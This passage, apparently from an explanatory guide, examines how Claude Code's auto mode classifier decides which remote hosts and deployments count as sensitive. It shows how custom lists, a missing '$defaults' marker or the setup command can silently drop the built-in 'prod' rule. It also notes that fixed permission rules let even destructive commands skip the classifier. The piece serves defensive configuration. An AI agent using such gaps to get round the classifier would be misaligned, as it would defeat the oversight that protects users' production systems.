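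Claude Code also has a menu for editing the lists. As Anthropic described it in September 2026, Claude Code inserts the marker automatically when a user adds a first rule to `allow`, `soft_deny` or `hard_deny`. For `environment`, which contains the "prod" default, Claude Code asks whether to replace the built-in entries and then opens their full text in an editor, where the user has to include the marker to keep them.

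### Naming a sensitive target

Including `"$defaults"` may not be enough to keep the "prod" rule. Anthropic also says that naming concrete targets in a sensitivity entry makes the protective rules apply to those targets "instead of the heuristic". Suppose a developer writes this:

```json
{
  "autoMode": {
    "environment": [
      "$defaults",
      "Sensitive remote targets: heron, ledger-7"
    ]
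  }
}
```

The developer's list includes `"$defaults"`, so the classifier receives the built-in text about "prod", but the list also names concrete targets. It is unclear whether payments-prod-2 is still a sensitive target. Anthropic presents `"$defaults"` as the way to add entries alongside the defaults, which suggests that it is. But the statement about concrete targets makes no exception for lists that include `"$defaults"`, and this suggests the opposite. The sample settings in the September guide don't resolve the question, because they add repositories, storage buckets and internal domains but no sensitive hosts.

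The answer may depend on how the built-in entry is worded and how a model interprets two entries about the same subject. `claude auto-mode defaults --label 'Sensitive remote targets'` should print the wording. `claude auto-mode config` prints the combined list but doesn't show how the classifier will apply it.

A developer can avoid the question by writing the name rule into the new entry:

`Sensitive remote targets: heron, ledger-7, and any host or namespace whose name contains prod or production`

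This should flag both kinds of host however the classifier treats the default. It also survives if someone later removes the marker.

By default, the entry for protected deployment namespaces uses the same heuristic as the entry for remote shells. Anthropic doesn't explain what happens to the namespaces entry when a developer replaces that heuristic, so a developer who only wants fewer blocks on remote shells might also change which deployments count as production.

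An organisation's control over its developers has a similar gap. Developers can't remove entries that an administrator has set centrally, but the built-in "prod" rule isn't one of them. A developer who names a single host in a personal settings file might replace the rule for all their sessions. An administrator can prevent this by writing the rule into the central settings.

### What the setup command saves

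A developer can also end up without the marker by running `/auto-mode-setup`, which drafts entries from a project's files and the agent's recent commands. If the developer already has entries, Claude Code first asks whether to add to the environment list or replace it. It then asks how the developer uses the project, scans the files and commands, and presents a draft. The developer must accept or discard the whole draft and can edit individual entries only afterwards, in the settings file.

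When the developer accepts the draft, Claude Code normally includes `"$defaults"` in any list of rules that the draft adds to. It leaves the marker out of the environment list because the draft already contains the unchanged built-in entries. This makes little difference at first. If the draft didn't change the entry for sensitive remote targets, the saved copy still contains the "prod" rule.

Anthropic doesn't discuss the longer-term effects, but a copied entry is ordinary text in the user's settings, so it presumably stops receiving updates. For example, version 2.1.257 introduced an environment entry about host containment, which covers things like whether the agent runs in a closed container and which cloud identity a task uses. The setup command was already available on some plans in version 2.1.228, so a developer who accepted a draft between those versions probably has a list without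 that entry.

The draft may also leave out sensitive targets that the agent hasn't used yet. This does little harm if the "prod" rule still catches some of them. It does more harm if the draft names a few sensitive hosts, because those names may replace the rule that would have flagged the others.

The problem can also spread to other projects. The command examines one project, but Claude Code saves the result in the user's settings file, which applies to all of them. Suppose a developer runs the command in the payments project and accepts a draft that names `payments-prod-2` and `heron` as sensitive. The developer then works on the warehouse system, whose live server is `stock-prod-1`. If naming those two hosts replaced the "prod" rule, auto mode no longer flags the warehouse server, even though the scan didn't cover that server and the developer never considered it.

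The developer can put `"$defaults"` back by hand. Deleting the copied built-in entries at the same time would be sensible, since the classifier might otherwise receive old and new versions of the same instruction. The setup command is still worth using. After saving a draft, Claude Code also offers to remove fixed rules that automatically approve destructive commands, and removing them could easily prevent more harm than an outdated entry causes.

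### Replacement, combination and exceptions in the inventory

In the invented inventory, the name rule flags 35 of the 50 sensitive targets and the list contains 30. Suppose 20 targets are in both groups. Then the name rule alone protects 15, the list alone protects 10, and five are unprotected. The table also assumes that the two ordinary targets on the list don't match the name rule. In the last column, 60 ordinary targets that match the name rule are exempt because somebody has checked them and found them harmless. The last three rows give total penalties, with one false alarm as the unit.

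| | Name rule | List | Both | Both, with 60 exceptions |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Sensitive targets flagged, of 50 | 35 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Ordinary targets flagged, of 950 | 95 | 2 | 97 | 37 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 27% | 94% | 32% | 55% |
| Cost if a miss costs 5 false alarms | 170 | 102 | 122 | 62 |
| Cost if a miss costs 30 false alarms | 545 | 602 | 247 | 187 |
| Cost if a miss costs 100 false alarms | 1,595 | 2,002 | 597 | 537 |

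Replacing the name rule with the list loses 15 hits, gains 10 and removes 93 false alarms. Because this is a net loss of five hits, the list does worse than the name rule if a miss is more than about 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

That threshold treats all sensitive targets as equally important. People probably list the targets they would most hate to lose, so the 10 hits gained may matter more than the 15 dropped. If they matter 1.5 times as much on average, the gains and losses cancel out (10 × 1.5 = 15), and the list does better whatever weight false alarms are given, because it produces fewer of them.

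The company can also keep both the default and the list. Compared with the list alone, this prevents 15 misses and adds 95 false alarms, so it is better if a miss is more than about 6 times as bad as a false alarm (95/15 = 6.3). With the 60 exceptions, it adds only 35 false alarms, and the threshold falls to about 2.3. Most people would consider losing a customer database more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

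Dropping the name rule is the same as exempting every unlisted "prod" host at once, without checking any of them. There are 110 such hosts in the inventory, and 15 of them (14%) are sensitive. To decide whether to exempt one host, let p be the probability that it is sensitive and C the cost of a miss in false alarms. An exemption saves one false alarm with probability 1 − p and causes a miss with probability p, so it is worthwhile if

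1 − p > p × C, or p < 1 / (1 + C)

If a miss is as bad as 30 false alarms, the person exempting a host should be at least 97% sure that it is harmless. If a miss is as bad as 100, they should be 99% sure, and a single mistake among the 60 exceptions would outweigh the false alarms that the other 59 prevent.

How much the list adds depends on how many of its targets the name rule already catches. If the two methods picked sensitive targets independently, they would share about 21 (50 × 0.7 × 0.6), so an overlap of 20 is close to chance. A real list could overlap more, because hosts with "prod" in their names are easy to think of. If all 30 listed targets had such names, the list would add nothing. The most useful entries are ones like heron, which the name rule misses.

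The table also counts every flagged target as one false alarm, but a flag on a remote target matters only when the agent tries to open a shell or forward a port there. One demonstration server that a developer uses every day may cause most of the wrong blocks, even if sixty ordinary "prod" hosts that no agent ever visits are also flagged. A short list of exceptions for the busiest hosts could therefore remove more interruptions than the count suggests.

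### When replacement makes sense

The best argument for replacing the name rule is that a list can be complete. If a team has twelve hosts, all defined in one configuration file, and the same two people approve every change, they can check the whole list in a few minutes and will know when a new host appears. If only one unlisted "prod" host in the inventory were sensitive, instead of 15, keeping the name rule would be worthwhile only if missing that host did more harm than the rule's 95 false alarms. If the list included every sensitive host, the name rule would add only false alarms.

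Replacing the default with a list also suits companies where "prod" in a name doesn't help identify production systems. If a company called Prodigy puts its name in every host name, a literal text search for "prod" flags every host. A model might ignore the company name, but the company would be relying on it to do so every time.

A list also makes it clearer who is responsible. Each entry can have an owner, a reason and a review date, so there is someone to ask why `ledger-7` is listed. Nobody at the company decided that `prod-mirror-test` was sensitive; its name just matches a vendor's rule. Anthropic advises people to omit `"$defaults"` only if they intend to take full ownership of the list. They should then print the built-in rules, copy them and review each one against their own systems. However, a list doesn't protect a database that its owner forgot to add.

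Anthropic also recommends editing the built-in baseline "rather than starting from scratch". Its engineers warned that "any list will inevitably be incomplete", even though they had based their own on real usage. Their list identifies permission rules that would let almost any code run, which Claude Code suspends when a session enters auto mode. It covers types of permission rule, not hosts, but a small team listing its databases from memory has less information to work from.

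The evidence that replacement would noticeably reduce interruptions is weak. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under manual approval, the previous default. Auto mode had the "prod" default from June 2026, so the improvement doesn't depend on removing it.

Before replacing a default, a company can estimate how many blocks the change might prevent. Since October 15, 2026, Claude Code's telemetry has recorded the classifier's verdicts and, if an administrator turns on detailed logging, the built-in rule that each block matched. If only two of last month's 200 blocks came from the rule about remote shells, replacing the "prod" default would hardly help. If 150 did, the company should check which hosts were involved before choosing between exceptions and a new list.

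### Safeguards

A company that wants both the precision of a list and the protection of the name rule has several options, but none of the evidence for them comes from tests with AI agents.

| Safeguard | What it adds in the inventory | Closest evidence |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Keep the name rule and the list | Flags the 15 unlisted "prod" targets | A comparison of phishing toolbars |
| List exceptions | Removes false alarms, but no misses | Mixed experience with code scanners and log filters |
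| Run the new list silently | Reveals omissions among targets that agents reach | Established practice, but no measured results |
| Alert on unlisted "prod" names | Reveals the 15 omissions, but doesn't block anything | Audits that compared two copies of a watchlist |
| Require an owner and a label at creation | Can cover new targets with names like heron | None that measures coverage |

**Keeping both** the default and the list has the strongest support. As long as the classifier applies both, the combination flags at least as many sensitive targets as either one alone. In the 2009 study of phishing toolbars, those that used general rules as well as a blocklist also did better on new sites, though phishing sites are a very different kind of target.

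Exceptions make the combination tolerable, and they are best written in auto mode's prose entries. A developer could add "except product-catalog-dev, a developer's copy of the catalogue" to the entry for sensitive remote targets, and the other safety rules would still apply to that host. A fixed permission rule that allows every `ssh product-catalog-dev` command is riskier, because matching commands, even one that deletes everything on the machine, normally skip the classifier.

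Exceptions should name particular hosts, because an exception for any host with "test" in its name could fail in the same way as CodeQL's exclusions. It also helps to include the reason. Anthropic's sample exception allows deployments to a staging environment because it is isolated from production and resets every night. Anyone who later connects the environment to live data can see that the exception no longer holds.

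**Running the new list silently** means recording what it would have done while the old rule stays in force. Superlinked, a software company, describes a similar approach for a tool that compares an agent's actions with a record of its normal behaviour. By default, the tool runs in "watch" mode, which labels unusual actions `WOULD-BLOCK` but lets them through. The user can switch on blocking later. Superlinked compares this to how companies introduce a web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website.

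This is a vendor's description of good practice, without data on how many mistakes a trial catches. The tool is also a poor substitute for a list of sensitive targets. In Superlinked's example, restarting a different pod (a group of containers in a cluster) still looks like a normal restart, but that pod might handle payments.

A company could run a silent trial in Claude Code with a hook that inspects each command before it runs. The hook would search for "prod", look up the target in the new list and record any disagreement, while auto mode kept using the old rule. The company could then review each target that the name rule flagged and the list didn't.

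The main weakness of a trial is that agents may not reach the important targets while it runs. If agents connect to a database once every 90 days on average, at random times, the chance that a two-week trial includes a connection is about 14% (1 − e^(−14/90)), and for a 90-day trial it is about 63%. A trial also can't reveal the five sensitive targets in the inventory that neither method flags, unless somebody reviews the unflagged targets.

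**An alert on unlisted "prod" names** doesn't depend on what agents do. A scheduled script can compare the company's full inventory with the list and report every name that contains "prod" but isn't on the list. In the invented company, the first report would contain 110 names. If somebody reviews them all correctly and adds the 15 sensitive ones, the list will have 45 hits and two false alarms, which is better than any column in the table above. It is then reasonable to replace the name rule with the list, at least for existing targets.

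The company would still need the alert for new hosts. The alert doesn't protect anything until somebody reads it and updates the list, and an agent could reach a new production server before then. The airport experiments also suggest that people will start to dismiss alerts that are usually wrong, so the script should report each name once and record the answer. Otherwise somebody would have to clear `reproducer-04` every morning. Auditors did find real omissions by comparing the two copies of the terrorist watchlist, but those copies were supposed to be identical, so any difference was an error. Here, 95 of the 110 differences would be harmless.

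**Labels at creation** are the only safeguard of the five that can cover a new database named heron before an agent uses it. The tool that creates databases would not create one until someone had entered an owner and stated whether a wrong command could do serious harm. A script could then add databases marked sensitive to the list. This should slow the loss of coverage as infrastructure changes, but how much depends on how carefully people answer. If the form defaults to "not sensitive", many people will probably leave it that way.

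A requirement doesn't guarantee compliance either, as the FBI's missed watchlist nominations showed. Engineers may also bypass the tool, and labels go out of date. The owner's name is useful even if the sensitivity label is wrong, because someone who sees an unfamiliar machine such as `bookings-staging` in an agent's logs can ask the owner what it does.
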